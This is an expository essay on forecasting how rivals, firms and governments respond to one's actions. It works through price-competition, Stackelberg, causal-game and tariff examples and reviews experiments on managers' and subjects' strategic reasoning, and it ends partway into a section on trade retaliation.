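# Anticipating how other agents respond to one's own actions

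## What changes when the world contains other agents

An action among other agents has direct effects, and it also changes how other people, firms or machines behave. A shop that lowers its prices sells more the same day, but within the week a competitor may lower its prices too and win back some of the new customers. To judge whether the price cut is worthwhile, the shop has to forecast both effects. The second is usually harder to forecast because it depends on what someone else wants, sees and believes. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcomes depend on several decision-makers, developed around this problem. Economists and computer scientists have since built their own tools for it, and it also arises in trade policy, airport security, central banking, lending and programs that play board games.

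The planner is the agent whose action is in question and whose forecast may be wrong. A responder is any agent whose behaviour may change because of the planner's action, and a response is a change that would not have happened without that action. A rival's price cut, for example, is not a response if the rival would have made it anyway. A fixed-behaviour forecast predicts the consequences of an action assuming that no one else changes their behaviour, while a response-inclusive forecast includes a prediction of how others will respond.

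### Crusoe and the trader

Ordinary means-end planning consists roughly of settling on a goal, listing the available actions, using a model of the world to predict where each would lead, and taking the one that leads nearest to the goal. An engineer building a dam can plan this way. The river may be hard to predict, but the timing of its floods does not depend on what the engineer has prepared for, so probabilities are enough to deal with the uncertainty.

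*Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, contrasts Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island, with a participant in an exchange economy (starting on p. 9). Crusoe has certain goods, wants and physical facts to reckon with, and getting as much satisfaction as he can from them is an ordinary maximization problem. The participant also wants as much as he can get, but his result depends partly on variables controlled by other people, who are pursuing their own maxima and taking him into account. He cannot treat their choices like the weather, because they reason about his choices when making their own. Adding a second person to the island would therefore change the kind of problem Crusoe faces, whereas adding more goods, or more uses for each, would only make his calculation longer.

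The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster named the two ways of reasoning in *Ulysses and the Sirens*, and philosophers and social scientists now use his terms. A parametrically rational agent treats its surroundings as constants (parameters) and picks the best action given them. A strategically rational agent takes into account that its surroundings include other agents, that it is part of their surroundings, and that they know this. Elster thought only human beings were capable of strategic behaviour. Parametric reasoning is all the dam builder needs, but it goes wrong when the supposed constants are people who can change what they do. If everybody in a group reasons parametrically, each person expects to be the only one who changes, and these forecasts cannot all be right. Researchers have looked for this habit among managers and in the laboratory, but two small markets are enough to show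 its effects.

### A price cut that backfires

Two firms sell similar but not identical goods, say two brands of coffee. Each firm's sales fall with its own price and rise with the other's:

q₁ = 100 − 2p₁ + p₂  and  q₂ = 100 − 2p₂ + p₁

Production costs nothing, so profit is price times quantity. Both firms charge 50, and each sells 50 units and earns 2,500.

Firm 1 considers a cut. Its profit is p₁(100 − 2p₁ + p₂), and for any given p₂ that expression peaks where 100 − 4p₁ + p₂ = 0, which means at

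p₁ = (100 + p₂) / 4

An agent's best response is the choice that serves it best, given what the others do. The formula is firm 1's best-response function, which gives its best response to any price firm 2 might charge. If firm 2 charges 50, firm 1's best response is to charge 37.5. Firm 1 would then sell 75 units and earn 2,812.5, a gain of 312.5. This is the fixed-behaviour forecast, and 37.5 is the optimal price if firm 2 stays at 50.

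Firm 2, however, has just lost a quarter of its sales. If it keeps its price at 50, it sells 37.5 units and earns 1,875. The same formula, with the roles exchanged, gives 34.375 as its best response to firm 1's price of 37.5, which raises its profit to about 2,363. At the new pair of prices, firm 1 sells 59.375 units and earns about 2,227. Its price cut was forecast to raise its profit by 312.5 but has lowered it by about 273. The forecast was off by about 586 because firm 2's price fell by 15.625, and each unit of that fall took one sale, worth 37.5, from firm 1.

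Firm 1 would now do slightly better at a price of about 33.6, firm 2 would reply, and the prices would eventually settle at 33⅓, with each firm earning 2,222. Anticipating only one reply gave a forecast within five of the final figure, but only because the replies in this market shrink fast, with each price change a quarter the size of the one before. If each reply were nearly as large as the move before it, anticipating only one would make the forecast much less accurate.

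The comparison also assumes that firm 2 would have stayed at 50 if firm 1 had done nothing. Only then is the old profit of 2,500 the right baseline. But firm 2 has the same incentive to cut, since 50 is not its best response to 50 either. If firm 2 was about to go to 37.5 regardless, firm 1 would earn 1,875 by holding at 50 and 2,227 by cutting to 37.5, even after firm 2 replies with 34.375. The cut then looks sensible. So a forecast that includes the rival's response needs to predict both what the rival will do if the planner acts and what it will do if the planner does not. People who have learned to ask how a rival will react can still forget to ask what it will do if they don't act.

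### An output increase that looks foolish

Someone who ignores how others will respond can also miss a good move. In a market of the kind Antoine Augustin Cournot analysed in 1838, two firms sell an identical product and each chooses how much to bring to market. The price adjusts so that everything sells. Here it is 120 minus total output, and production again costs nothing. Both firms produce 40, so the price is 40 and each earns 1,600.

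Firm 1's profit is q₁(120 − q₁ − q₂), so its best response is q₁ = (120 − q₂) / 2. When firm 2 produces 40, firm 1's best response is also 40. A planner who assumes firm 2 will stay at 40 therefore sees no reason to change firm 1's output. Raising it to 60 looks like a mistake, because total output would rise to 100, the price would drop to 20, and firm 1's profit would fall to 1,200.

But suppose firm 2 sees firm 1's output of 60 before choosing its own. Its best response is then 30. Total output is 90, the price is 30, and firm 1 earns 1,800, which is 200 more than before. Firm 2 earns 900. Firm 2's cut of ten units raises the price by ten on each of firm 1's sixty units, which accounts for the entire difference of 600 between the two forecasts.

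A game in which one agent moves first and the other sees the move before choosing is a Stackelberg game, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, with the first mover as leader and the second as follower. Backward induction is the standard way to solve it. Start with the agent who moves last and work out what it will do after every possible earlier move; then put those replies into the earlier mover's problem and solve that. Here the follower will produce (120 − q₁) / 2 whatever the leader does, so the leader's profit is

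q₁(120 − q₁ − (120 − q₁) / 2) = q₁(60 − q₁ / 2)

which peaks at q₁ = 60. The jump that looked foolish is the best move the leader has.

Backward induction also shows which threats to believe. Firm 2 might announce that it will answer any increase by flooding the market until the price is zero. If firm 1 believed this, it would stay at 40 units. But once firm 1's 60 units are on their way, carrying out the threat would earn firm 2 nothing, while backing down would earn it 900. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova, 2025), a review of how causal and game-theoretic models fit together, describes non-credible threats as those that a rational player has no incentive to carry out when the time comes. The solution concept of subgame perfect equilibrium excludes such threats by requiring the strategies to make sense in every part of the game that play could reach,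 including the parts it never does.

The leader has a credibility problem too. Once firm 2 has settled on 30, firm 1's best response is 45 rather than 60, which would earn it 2,025. If firm 2 expects firm 1 to cut back to 45, it has no reason to go as low as 30. The 1,800 therefore depends on firm 1 having made a commitment, which means binding itself in advance to a choice or rule so that others respond to it. Building the larger plant or signing delivery contracts with penalties might do that, but a press release probably would not.

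Why did the response hurt in the first market and help in the second? Write the planner's payoff as u(a, b), where a is its own action and b the responder's, and let b = r(a) be the responder's best-response function. Then

du/da = ∂u/∂a + (∂u/∂b) · r′(a)

A fixed-behaviour forecast keeps the first term and drops the second. The second term is how much the responder's action affects the planner, multiplied by how strongly that action responds to the planner's. In the coffee market r′ is +¼, so when firm 1 cuts its price, its rival cuts too, which hurts firm 1. In the output market r′ is −½, so when firm 1, the leader, produces more, the follower produces less, which helps firm 1. Economists call the first pattern strategic complements and the second strategic substitutes. When either factor is close to zero, the second term hardly matters, and the planner can plan as the dam builder does.

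### What a Nash equilibrium holds fixed

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per agent, each a best response to the rest. The outputs (40, 40) form one when the two firms choose at the same time, and so do the coffee prices (33⅓, 33⅓). To check a candidate, we compare each agent's strategy with its alternatives while holding the other agents' strategies fixed. This resembles the fixed-behaviour forecast, so a reader could suspect that the central concept of game theory contains the same mistake.

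An agent can evaluate a deviation by holding the other agents' actions fixed if they won't see the deviation until after they have chosen. Suppose firm 1 secretly brings 60 units to market while firm 2's 40 are already on the ship. Firm 2 cannot respond to a change it has not seen, so firm 1 will earn 1,200.

The definition still works when other players can see one's move, because it holds their strategies fixed, not their actions. Vonk and colleagues define a strategy as a complete plan that specifies what a player will do in every situation it might face. In the output market, the follower's strategy is the rule "produce half of whatever is left of 120". If the leader raises its output from 40 to 60, the rule stays the same, but the follower's output falls from 40 to 30. A planner makes the mistake only if it treats the other side's action as fixed when that action depends on the planner's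 own. Firms that compete every week are in this situation even if they set each week's prices simultaneously, since next week's price can depend on this week's.

The test shows whether a pattern of behaviour would be stable if everyone expected it. What happens after somebody departs from the pattern depends on who notices and when, which the test doesn't cover.

### Causal games

The usual notations of game theory leave that dependence implicit. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) makes it explicit with a formalism based on the causal Bayesian network, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects, in which every variable has a probability distribution given its immediate causes. To predict the effect of an intervention, one sets a variable to a value from outside, deletes the arrows that lead into it, and leaves every other variable's distribution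 given its immediate causes unchanged. This assumes that changing how one variable is determined does not alter how the others work. The assumption holds for rivers but often fails for agents, because they choose their rules of behaviour based on how everything else works.

A causal game contains chance variables, decisions, and utilities (the agents' payoffs). Hammond and colleagues give each of these variables a mechanism variable, which holds the rule that determines that variable's value. The rule is a probability distribution for a chance variable and a decision rule for a decision, which gives the probability of each choice based on what the agent can see when choosing. Arrows between mechanism variables show which rules depend on which others, and they can form a cycle because A's best rule may depend on B's and B's on A's. A "rationality relation" describes how each agent arrives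 at its rule. Agents are usually assumed to choose a best response, but the relation can also describe an agent that settles for a good-enough option.

When other agents are present, we need to distinguish two kinds of intervention. A post-policy intervention changes an ordinary variable after the agents have chosen their decision rules, so those rules stay the same. A pre-policy intervention changes a mechanism variable before they choose, and its effects spread along the arrows into the rules of every agent that has reason to adapt. We compute the effect of a post-policy intervention by solving the original game and then altering it, and that of a pre-policy intervention by altering the game before solving it. The distinction depends on what the agents know when they choose their rules, and need not match the order of the moves.

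The paper's running example is a version of Michael Spence's job-market game. A worker is hard-working or lazy with equal probability and decides whether to go to university. A firm sees whether the worker has a degree, but not whether the worker is hard-working, and decides whether to hire. A job is worth 5 to the worker, while going to university lowers a hard worker's payoff by 1 and a lazy worker's by 2. The firm gains 3 from hiring a hard worker, loses 2 from hiring a lazy one and loses 1 from turning a hard worker away. The firm therefore does better to hire whenever the probability that the worker is hard-working is above one third.

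The game has several equilibria. In one kind, nobody goes to university, the firm hires people without degrees, and the worker gets 5. In another, everybody goes, the firm hires graduates, and the worker averages 3.5. In a third, half of the hard workers go, and the worker gets 4. Suppose someone now forces the worker to go to university. In the first kind of equilibrium, the firm's rule for graduates has never been used, so it could be anything. The worker loses an average of 1.5 and gets no job if the rule is to reject graduates, but ends up with 3.5 if the rule is to hire them. If the firm learns of the compulsion before it sets its rule, it knows that a degree carries no information and that half of the graduates are hard workers, which is above its threshold, so it hires them all.

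| What happens to the worker | Worker's expected payoff if the firm does not know | If the firm knows |
|---|---|---|
| University is compulsory | −1.5 to 3.5 | 3.5 |
| A fair lottery decides who goes | 1.75 to 4.25 | 4.25 |

Hammond and colleagues calculate the entries for compulsory university with an uninformed firm, giving the two end values, and for the lottery with an informed firm. The other two entries follow from the same payoffs. In this game, the firm's ability to adapt never hurts the worker and may help the worker a great deal.

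In the worst case, −1.5, the firm turns down a worker with a degree whom it would have hired without one, so its behaviour has changed even though its rule has not. Some responses are already part of a standing rule, like a pricing program that matches any competitor within the hour, while others require the agent to revise the rule. A post-policy calculation includes only the first kind, and a true fixed-behaviour forecast includes neither.

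Past experience can mislead even where nobody revises anything. Vonk and colleagues describe a state that sends an adversary explicit warnings when its forces are strong and vague ones when they are weak. In the equilibrium they examine, the adversary ignores the message and attacks only when the state is weak. The state's payoff is 1 whenever it sends an explicit warning, because it sends them only when it is strong enough not to be attacked. If its allies make it send explicit warnings all the time, its average payoff drops to 0, because the adversary still attacks when the state is weak.

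Hammond and colleagues also apply their method to a real proposal. The Financial Conduct Authority, a British regulator, wanted to stop home insurers from charging existing customers more than new ones, and expected customers to be better off on average. Any single price between the two old ones would have saved loyal customers money. Using figures from the British market, the researchers estimate that the old prices were £206 for new customers and £244 for renewals. They estimate that once firms adapt to the ban, the firm with 60 per cent of the customers charges £288 and the other charges £250, which leaves the average customer about £29 worse off. Their explanation is that switching costs £38 and 28 per cent of customers never switch, so firms would rather charge captive customers more than compete for the rest.

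That reasoning is plausible, but the prices fail the paper's own equilibrium test because one firm can always gain by changing its price. At £288 and £250, the larger firm's active customers are indifferent between staying and leaving. If they stay, the smaller firm could double its profit by charging a pound less. If they leave, the larger firm could win them back by cutting its own price by a pound. The case therefore illustrates reasonably well how a response could overturn a regulator's forecast, but it is poor evidence that this response would have done so. A forecast that includes responses also depends on a model of the responder, which can be wrong too.

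### When only some agents see the change

Everyone can adapt to a pre-policy intervention and no one can adapt to a post-policy one, but real changes are often known to some people and not others. A firm may know about a new hiring quota when the applicants don't, or an applicant may have a second offer that the firm doesn't know about. In *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024) extend the formalism to such cases. They show that any intervention can be built from four basic operations: fixing an ordinary variable, fixing a mechanism variable, adding a variable and removing one. They also prove that these operations can be ordered so that each agent, at some point in the sequence, faces exactly the game it believes it is playing. Each stage of the calculation finds an equilibrium, fixes the decision rules of the agents who will learn nothing further,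 and applies the next set of changes. This is computationally intractable in general, so for now it suits small games.

A reward that only some agents know about can do harm. In the version of the Prisoner's Dilemma that Mishra and colleagues use, two prisoners serve one year each if both keep quiet and two each if both confess; if only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves five. Both confess, for a total of four years. Suppose the authorities then waive the sentence for mutual silence but tell only Alice. In the game as she sees it, mutual silence is now a second equilibrium. Bob doesn't know about the waiver, so he still confesses. If Alice chooses between her two options at random, the expected total rises to four and a half years. The random choice is an assumption, and a more suspicious Alice would confess too. But a planner who assumed that both prisoners knew about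 the waiver would not have foreseen that it could increase the total.

Visibility matters most for commitment. Mishra and colleagues take up a small game from earlier work on the subject, with the leader's payoff first in each cell:

| | Follower plays L | Follower plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays T | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays B | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

Whatever the follower does, T gives the leader one more than B. A leader that treats the follower's behaviour as fixed will therefore never choose B. Without commitment, the players choose T and L, and the leader gets 2. If the leader visibly commits to B, the follower switches to R and the leader gets 3. Committing to a coin toss between T and B raises the leader's average to 3.5, since R remains the follower's best response. The best commitment is to play T two thirds of the time and B otherwise, which gives the leader about 3.67 on average,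 provided that the follower, who is then indifferent between L and R, still chooses R.

If the leader keeps its commitment to B secret, the follower goes on playing L, because nothing it can see has changed. The paper's text gives the leader's payoff as 2, but the paper's matrix gives 1 for B against L, so the leader ends up worse off than if it had never committed.

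## How often managers and experimental subjects forecast reactions

A price cut that looks profitable can lose money once a rival responds. In *Reasoning About Competitive Reactions*, Montgomery, Moore and Urbany (2003) found plenty of anecdotes but hardly any evidence about how often managers overlook such responses. They distinguish three ways of thinking about a competitor. A manager may describe it, for example by listing its strengths or current prices, predict what it will do next, or predict how it will react to the manager's own decision. The researchers call the third way strategic competitive reasoning, which is a response-inclusive forecast limited to competitors.

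### What managers mention

In the first study, business-school students interviewed managers who had recently helped decide on a price change or a new product. Of the 107 interviews, 101 were complete, 57 about prices and 44 about new products. The students, who did not know what the researchers were looking for, asked what the key considerations had been, and then what questions the managers would ask when considering a similar move today.

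The second study used Markstrat, a simulation in which teams manage the marketing of competing firms. Each team's results depend substantially on what the other teams do, so players had good reason to think that competitors mattered. After three rounds, 47 executives wrote down the factors they would consider when choosing a market segment for their next product, raising an advertising budget and cutting a price.

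In each study, two coders sorted the answers into categories. Across both studies, 89 per cent of the managers mentioned internal factors such as costs, capacity and profit targets, 82 per cent mentioned customers, and 65 per cent mentioned the market in general. Competitors were mentioned by 78 per cent, and the coders put each of these managers in one of three groups according to how far their thinking about competitors went. Of all managers, 56 per cent went no further than competitors' past or current behaviour, 16 per cent considered their expected future actions, and 6 per cent considered their expected reactions.

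The figures vary a good deal between decisions. The table gives the percentage of managers in each group:

| Decision | Any mention of competitors | Past or current behaviour only | Expected actions, but not reactions | Expected reactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New product, looking back | 66 | 57 | 7 | 2 |
| Price, looking back | 74 | 58 | 11 | 5 |
| New product, looking ahead | 55 | 48 | 2 | 5 |
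| Price, looking ahead | 62 | 33 | 11 | 18 |
| Choice of segment, Markstrat | 81 | 56 | 21 | 4 |
| More advertising, Markstrat | 75 | 54 | 21 | 0 |
| Price cut, Markstrat | 95 | 55 | 23 | 17 |

Managers mentioned reactions mainly when the decision was about price. Of the 57 who discussed a price change, about three mentioned reactions when recalling the decision and about ten did when imagining a similar one today. Several regretted not having thought about reactions at the time, so some of the rise may reflect learning. The wording may also explain some of it, since people speculate more when asked what questions they would ask than when asked what they remember.

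A more serious weakness is that coders can count only what people mention. A manager who always allows for the rival's reply may find it too obvious to list, or may say "competitors' prices" and mean the prices they will charge next month. Another may mention reactions and then give them no thought. The 6 per cent is therefore a poor estimate of how many managers considered reactions. Comparisons between decisions are more informative because the same 47 executives answered the same kind of question about price and advertising. Seventeen per cent mentioned reactions in one case and none did in the other. A more direct test would have asked each manager what the rival would charge if the firm cut its price and what the rival would charge if it didn't.

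A manager who wonders whether customers will tolerate a price increase is also predicting a reaction, so 6 per cent is not the share of managers who forecast any response at all.

### The reasons managers gave

In their third study, Montgomery and colleagues showed the pooled percentages to 96 other experienced managers and asked them to explain the results. Thirty were experts, either specialists in competitive intelligence and related work or trustees of the Marketing Science Institute. The other 66 were executive MBA students. The managers found the results believable, giving them an average rating of 7.3 out of 10 for how well they matched expectations and experience.

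About 12 per cent of the managers blamed the difficulty of obtaining information about competitors, and a similar number blamed the difficulty of analysing it. Far more said that internal factors were more important (90 per cent), that the firm's culture discouraged such thinking (81 per cent), or that no amount of study would remove the uncertainty about competitors (58 per cent). "Culture" here includes an emphasis on short-term returns, a preference for things one can control, and the need to justify decisions to colleagues, which is harder to do with a guess about a rival than with a cost figure.

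The researchers conclude that managers neglect reactions more because they expect little benefit from predicting them than because predicting them is expensive. The researchers had expected both kinds of reason to come up about equally often. Of 101 participants in research seminars, most of them academics, only 39 per cent guessed the result correctly.

The researchers' ranking of benefit above cost depends partly on how they grouped the answers. They counted unresolvable uncertainty as a reason to expect little benefit, although they also describe it as a result of the high cost of information. The most popular answer, that internal factors are more important, nearly repeats the ranking that the respondents had just read. The respondents were also explaining that whole ranking, since the researchers had deliberately not drawn their attention to reactions. The experts, who had probably seen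 what competitor research costs, mentioned cost three times as often as the students did. The evidence that firms' habits of justification matter is fairly good, but the evidence for ranking benefit above cost is weaker.

Neglecting reactions can also be sensible. Montgomery and colleagues concede that managers who study reactions unnecessarily may waste considerable time and effort. They cite two earlier studies in which the most common response to a competitor's move was to do nothing. If rivals seldom respond, a forecast that assumes their behaviour will not change will usually be accurate, and improving on it may not be worth the effort.

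Consistent with this view, managers seem to think about reactions most in pricing decisions, where reactions are most likely. Earlier research found that price changes provoke reactions more often than other moves do, and respondents in the third study added that the effects of a reaction to a price change come sooner and are easier to see. But sensible neglect can't be the whole explanation. Only two of the 96 respondents suggested that firms had little effect on one another. In Markstrat, where each firm certainly did affect the others, 83 per cent of executives planning a price cut did not list competitors' reactions among the things they would consider.

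### Reactions that nobody noticed

Managers can learn how often competitors react only if they notice the reactions. Clark and Montgomery (1996), in *Perceiving Competitive Reactions*, tested whether they do, using an earlier version of Markstrat. Their 35 teams, with 61 MBA students and 100 executives in total, played in markets of five firms each. In every period from the third onwards, each team reported on a form which competitors it was reacting to and which had reacted to it. The researchers could then compare the reactions a team reported making with those its competitors had noticed.

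Each of the 510 comparisons covered one team and one competitor in one period. In 123 of them the competitor had reported a reaction, and the team noticed 26 of these and missed the other 97 (79 per cent). Teams also reported 49 reactions that the competitor had not reported. Overall, teams were right in 71 per cent of comparisons, but always answering "no reaction" would have been right in 76 per cent.

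Each reaction that a team missed was associated with performance about a fifth of a standard deviation lower in the next period, after controlling for the team's budget and starting position. Performance was measured as a combination of profit and market share. In the later rounds, each reaction that a team believed it had seen was associated with performance about a quarter of a standard deviation higher, whether or not the reaction was real. Clark and Montgomery therefore advise firms to assume, when in doubt, that a competitor did react. Seven years later, Montgomery and colleagues wrote that paranoia had neither helped nor hurt in this experiment, which does not match the original figures for the later rounds.

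These results share a weakness with the interviews. If a team wrote nothing about a competitor, the coders assumed that the team had perceived no reaction. Clark and Montgomery suggest that teams may have reported only large reactions. Successful teams may also have had more time to watch their competitors, in which case vigilance would be partly a result of success.

Even so, failing to notice competitors' reactions could help explain why managers expect so little from predicting them. Suppose a firm cuts its price, a competitor quietly offers discounts to its largest customers, and sales disappoint. If the firm never learns of the discounts, it may conclude that customers don't care much about price. It will then be no better at forecasting the competitor's reaction the next time it cuts its price.

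### Looking ahead in the laboratory

An experimenter can set the payoffs and ask people for a prediction separately from their move, so that a bad forecast can be told from a bad decision. The psychologists Trey Hedden and Jun Zhang did this in *What Do You Think I Think You Think?* (2002). Play in their games starts in cell A. The first player can stop there or move to B. At B the second player can stop or move to C, and at C the first player can stop or move to D. Both players receive their payoffs from the cell where play ends. Here is an example with that structure:

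| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First player's payoff | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Second player's payoff | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

A short-sighted second player at B compares the payoff of 3 for stopping there with the 4 available at C, and moves on. But at C the first player would continue to D, getting 4 instead of 2 and leaving the second player with 1. A second player who foresees this stops at B. The first player should therefore leave A if the second player is short-sighted, since play will end at D with a payoff of 4. If the second player looks ahead, leaving A brings the first player only 1, so it is better to stay and take 3.

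Most of Hedden and Zhang's participants began by predicting that the opponent would be short-sighted. When the opponent looked ahead, participants changed their predictions over many games, though some never did. Their mistake differs from the one managers seem to make, because they expected the opponent to respond but underestimated how far ahead it would look.

The games themselves may have made the opponent's reasoning hard to follow. A player has to keep track of eight numbers, and the two players' interests conflict in some cells and coincide in others. In *Levels of Theory-of-Mind Reasoning in Competitive Games* (2012), Adam Goodie, Prashant Doshi and Diana Young used simpler games in which one player's gain was always the other's loss. Each cell needed only one number, and what the opponent wanted was obvious. Most participants now expected the opponent to look ahead, so people can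 anticipate a reply to their reply, at least in simple contests. But when the opponent was in fact short-sighted, many still expected it to look ahead and made worse choices as a result.

In bargaining, it can be hard to tell why someone makes a poor move. People who make a generous offer may want to be fair, may believe the other person will reject anything less, or may have failed to work out what rejection would lead to. Johnson, Camerer and colleagues (2002) separated these explanations in *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction*, using a game with three rounds. The first player offers the second a share of $5.00. If the second player refuses, the sum shrinks to $2.50 and the second player makes an offer. If the first player refuses that, the sum shrinks to $1.25 and the first player makes the final offer.

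Backward induction starts from the final round, where the second player would accept almost nothing rather than get nothing, so the first player could keep about $1.25. In the middle round, the second player must therefore offer the first player $1.25, and keeps the other $1.25. Refusing the opening offer would bring the second player only $1.25, so the first player need not offer more than that. The average opening offer was $2.11.

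To find out why, Johnson and colleagues recorded which sums the players looked at on a computer display. Only players who had received instruction looked at the sums in the order that backward induction requires and for long enough. The researchers also had people bargain with computer players they knew would play the equilibrium strategy. These people presumably cared little about being fair to a machine, and they didn't need to guess how well it reasoned.

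An earlier version of *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction* reports that subjects initially offered other people 86 cents more than the equilibrium amount. When a computer replaced the other person, offers fell by 27 cents to $1.84. After instruction in backward induction, offers to the computer fell to $1.22, which eliminated the rest of the excess. The researchers attribute most of the excess to limited computation and some to fairness. Subjects may also have inferred from the instruction what the experimenters wanted, but they clearly learned a method they had not been using.

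When trained players bargained with untrained ones, offers ended up about halfway between the equilibrium of $1.25 and $2.11. That makes sense if the trained players learned that their opponents were untrained. Somebody who hasn't worked out the later rounds may refuse $1.25 as an insult, which halves the money. A planner who has solved the game can still make a bad offer by assuming that the responder has solved it too.

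Small stakes can't fully explain failures of backward induction. In *High-Stakes Failures of Backward Induction*, Klein Teeselink, van Dolder and colleagues (2022) studied more than 40 years of the American television show *The Price Is Right*, whose contestants play a sequential game that backward induction can solve, and found failures there too.

### Counting the steps

Level-k models assume that people reason about one another for a limited number of steps, and sort them into types by that number. A level-0 player follows some instinctive rule without thinking about the others. A level-1 player chooses a best response to level 0, a level-2 player chooses a best response to level 1, and so on. Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2010), in *Strategic Thinking*, review experiments on unfamiliar games and find that most players reason for one to three steps.

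The standard illustration is a guessing game in which everyone in a large group picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. Suppose level-0 players choose at random, so their guesses average 50. A level-1 player expects that average and picks 33⅓. A level-2 player expects everyone else to pick 33⅓ and picks about 22. A level-3 player picks about 15. The Nash equilibrium is for everyone to pick 0, because at any higher common guess each player would do better by guessing lower.

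Cognitive hierarchy models change one assumption. A level-2 player in a level-k model thinks that everybody else is at level 1, whereas in a cognitive hierarchy the same player expects a mixture of levels 0 and 1. In the version that Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong published in 2004, the share of players at level k follows a Poisson distribution,

f(k) = e^(−τ) τᵏ / k!

where τ is the average number of steps. Each player knows the relative frequencies of the levels below their own and ignores the possibility that anybody reasons as far as they do, or further. Take τ = 1.5, which is close to typical estimates. There are then three level-1 players for every two at level 0, so a level-2 player expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33⅓ = 40, and picks 26.7. The two models part company from this level on:

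| Level | Guess in the level-k model | Guess in the cognitive hierarchy, τ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 on average | 50 on average |
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 23.9 |

With these proportions, the cognitive hierarchy model predicts an average guess of 33.5. When the economist Rosemarie Nagel ran the game in the 1990s, first-round guesses averaged about 37. Many were near 33 or 22, and very few were 0. The winning number was therefore around 25, so anyone who played the equilibrium guess of 0 would have lost.

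The players in this game choose at the same time, so nobody can respond to anybody else's guess. A player's level is the number of rounds of other people's reasoning that the player allows for. A level-1 player corresponds to Elster's parametric agent, who takes the others' behavior as given, and a level-2 player expects the others to be parametric agents. In the coffee market, where both prices started at 50, 37.5 was the level-1 choice and 34.375 was the level-2 choice.

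A player's guess depends on what they believe about the other players as well as on what they can compute, so their level isn't a measure of intelligence. Someone able to reason through ten steps will still pick 22 if they expect everyone else to stop at one. The computer opponents in the bargaining experiment were useful because they removed the effect of beliefs about other players.

Crawford and colleagues think that these models often predict first attempts at a game better than equilibrium does, but they note that the models fall well short of predicting every departure from equilibrium. They add that the proportion of players at each level varies somewhat between settings and populations, and that people tend to converge on equilibrium with enough experience of closely similar games. In sufficiently simple games, even low-level players make the equilibrium choice, so their choices alone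 can't show how they reasoned.

A forecaster also has to decide what level-0 players do. An average of 50 is a natural assumption when they choose numbers between 0 and 100, but a price war or a trade negotiation may have no obvious starting point. A wrong assumption about level 0 carries through to every higher level, so the model has to be checked against behaviour in the setting where it will be used.

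### Entering a crowded market

Starting a business raises a related problem, because the opportunity that attracts one entrant is likely to attract others. Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo built a small version of it for *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999). In each round, players decided at the same time whether to enter a market with a fixed number of profitable places. The highest-ranked entrants, up to that number, shared $50, and every other entrant lost $10. In some rounds the ranking was random, and in others it depended on how well people did on a test of skill. If at least enough players enter to fill the c places, the total profit of E entrants is

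50 − 10(E − c)

which falls to zero when five more people enter than there are places.

According to a summary by the Innovation Growth Lab, entrants together earned an average of $16.87 a round when the ranking was random and lost $1.56 when it depended on skill. By the formula, that means about 3.3 surplus entrants in the random rounds and 5.2, nearly two more, when people were betting on their own ability. The entrants made a profit in 77 per cent of the random rounds and 40 per cent of the skill rounds.

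Camerer and Lovallo also asked the players to predict how many would enter. Most people who entered when skill counted expected the entrants as a group to lose money but expected to make some themselves. They had a reasonable idea of how many competitors there would be, so they had not forgotten about them, but they misjudged how good those competitors were compared with themselves.

Entry was especially heavy when the researchers had recruited people by telling them that the experiment would reward skill. Most of those who volunteered thought they were good at the task. According to Collins in *Overconfidence*, they seem to have overlooked that the other volunteers had selected themselves in the same way. Camerer and Lovallo call this reference group neglect. The players made their entry decisions at the same time, so they could not respond to one another's choices. But when they judged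 their chances, they did not allow for how the invitation had changed who took part.

In a later experiment by Moore and colleagues, which Collins describes, too many people entered a market when it looked easy to compete in, and too few when it looked difficult. Would-be entrants again gave too much weight to their own abilities and too little to their competitors'. They seem to have considered how well they would manage and forgotten that the market would be just as easy or hard for their competitors.

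## Tariffs and retaliation

A government that raises a tariff, which is a tax on imports, faces the same problem as the coffee seller. The tariff may benefit its country if the other country leaves its own trade policy alone, but it may backfire if the other country retaliates. Unlike most of the managers Montgomery and colleagues interviewed, trade economists have worried about retaliation for at least seventy years. Many of their forecasts include it, and we can compare those forecasts with what happened after the American tariffs of 2025 and 2026.

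### How a large importer can gain

Suppose a large country, Home, imports steel. Its buyers want 240 − p units when the price in Home is p, and foreign producers supply p* − 120 units when they receive p*. Without a tariff, both prices are 180 and Home imports 60 units. If Home charges a tariff of 40 a unit, the price in Home rises to 200, foreign producers receive 160, and imports fall to 40 units. Foreign producers bear half of the tariff because they would rather accept a lower price than lose even more sales.

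Home now pays foreigners 20 less for each of the 40 units it still imports, which saves it 800. It also gives up 20 units that its buyers valued at between 180 and 200 each and could have bought for 180, a loss of 200. Home therefore gains 600. Foreign producers lose 1,000, so the two countries together lose 400. Home's steel users are 1,000 worse off, and Home gains overall only because its government collects 1,600 in tariff revenue. The users don't share in the gain unless the government passes it on to them.

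To find the best tariff in general, let M be the quantity imported and t the tariff as a fraction of p*. Raising the tariff slightly lowers p*, which saves Home M times the fall. It also reduces imports, and each lost unit was worth t·p* more to Home's buyers than foreigners charged for it. At the best tariff these two effects balance:

t · p* · dM = M · dp*

which rearranges to

t = (dp*/p*) / (dM/M) = 1/e

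Here e is the foreign export-supply elasticity, the percentage by which foreign sellers increase the quantity they offer when the price they receive rises by 1 per cent. In the steel market e is 4 once the tariff is in place, so the best tariff is 25 per cent, or 40 on a price of 160. A small country can't push the price down because its suppliers can sell elsewhere at the world price, so e is practically infinite and the best tariff is zero.

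This argument already allows for one kind of response, since foreign producers supply less when they receive less. It leaves out the foreign government.

### When the partner has a tariff too

Suppose the country that sells steel to Home buys wheat from Home, in a market with the same numbers. Its own best tariff is then 25 per cent as well. The table shows each country's gain or loss compared with free trade, Home's first:

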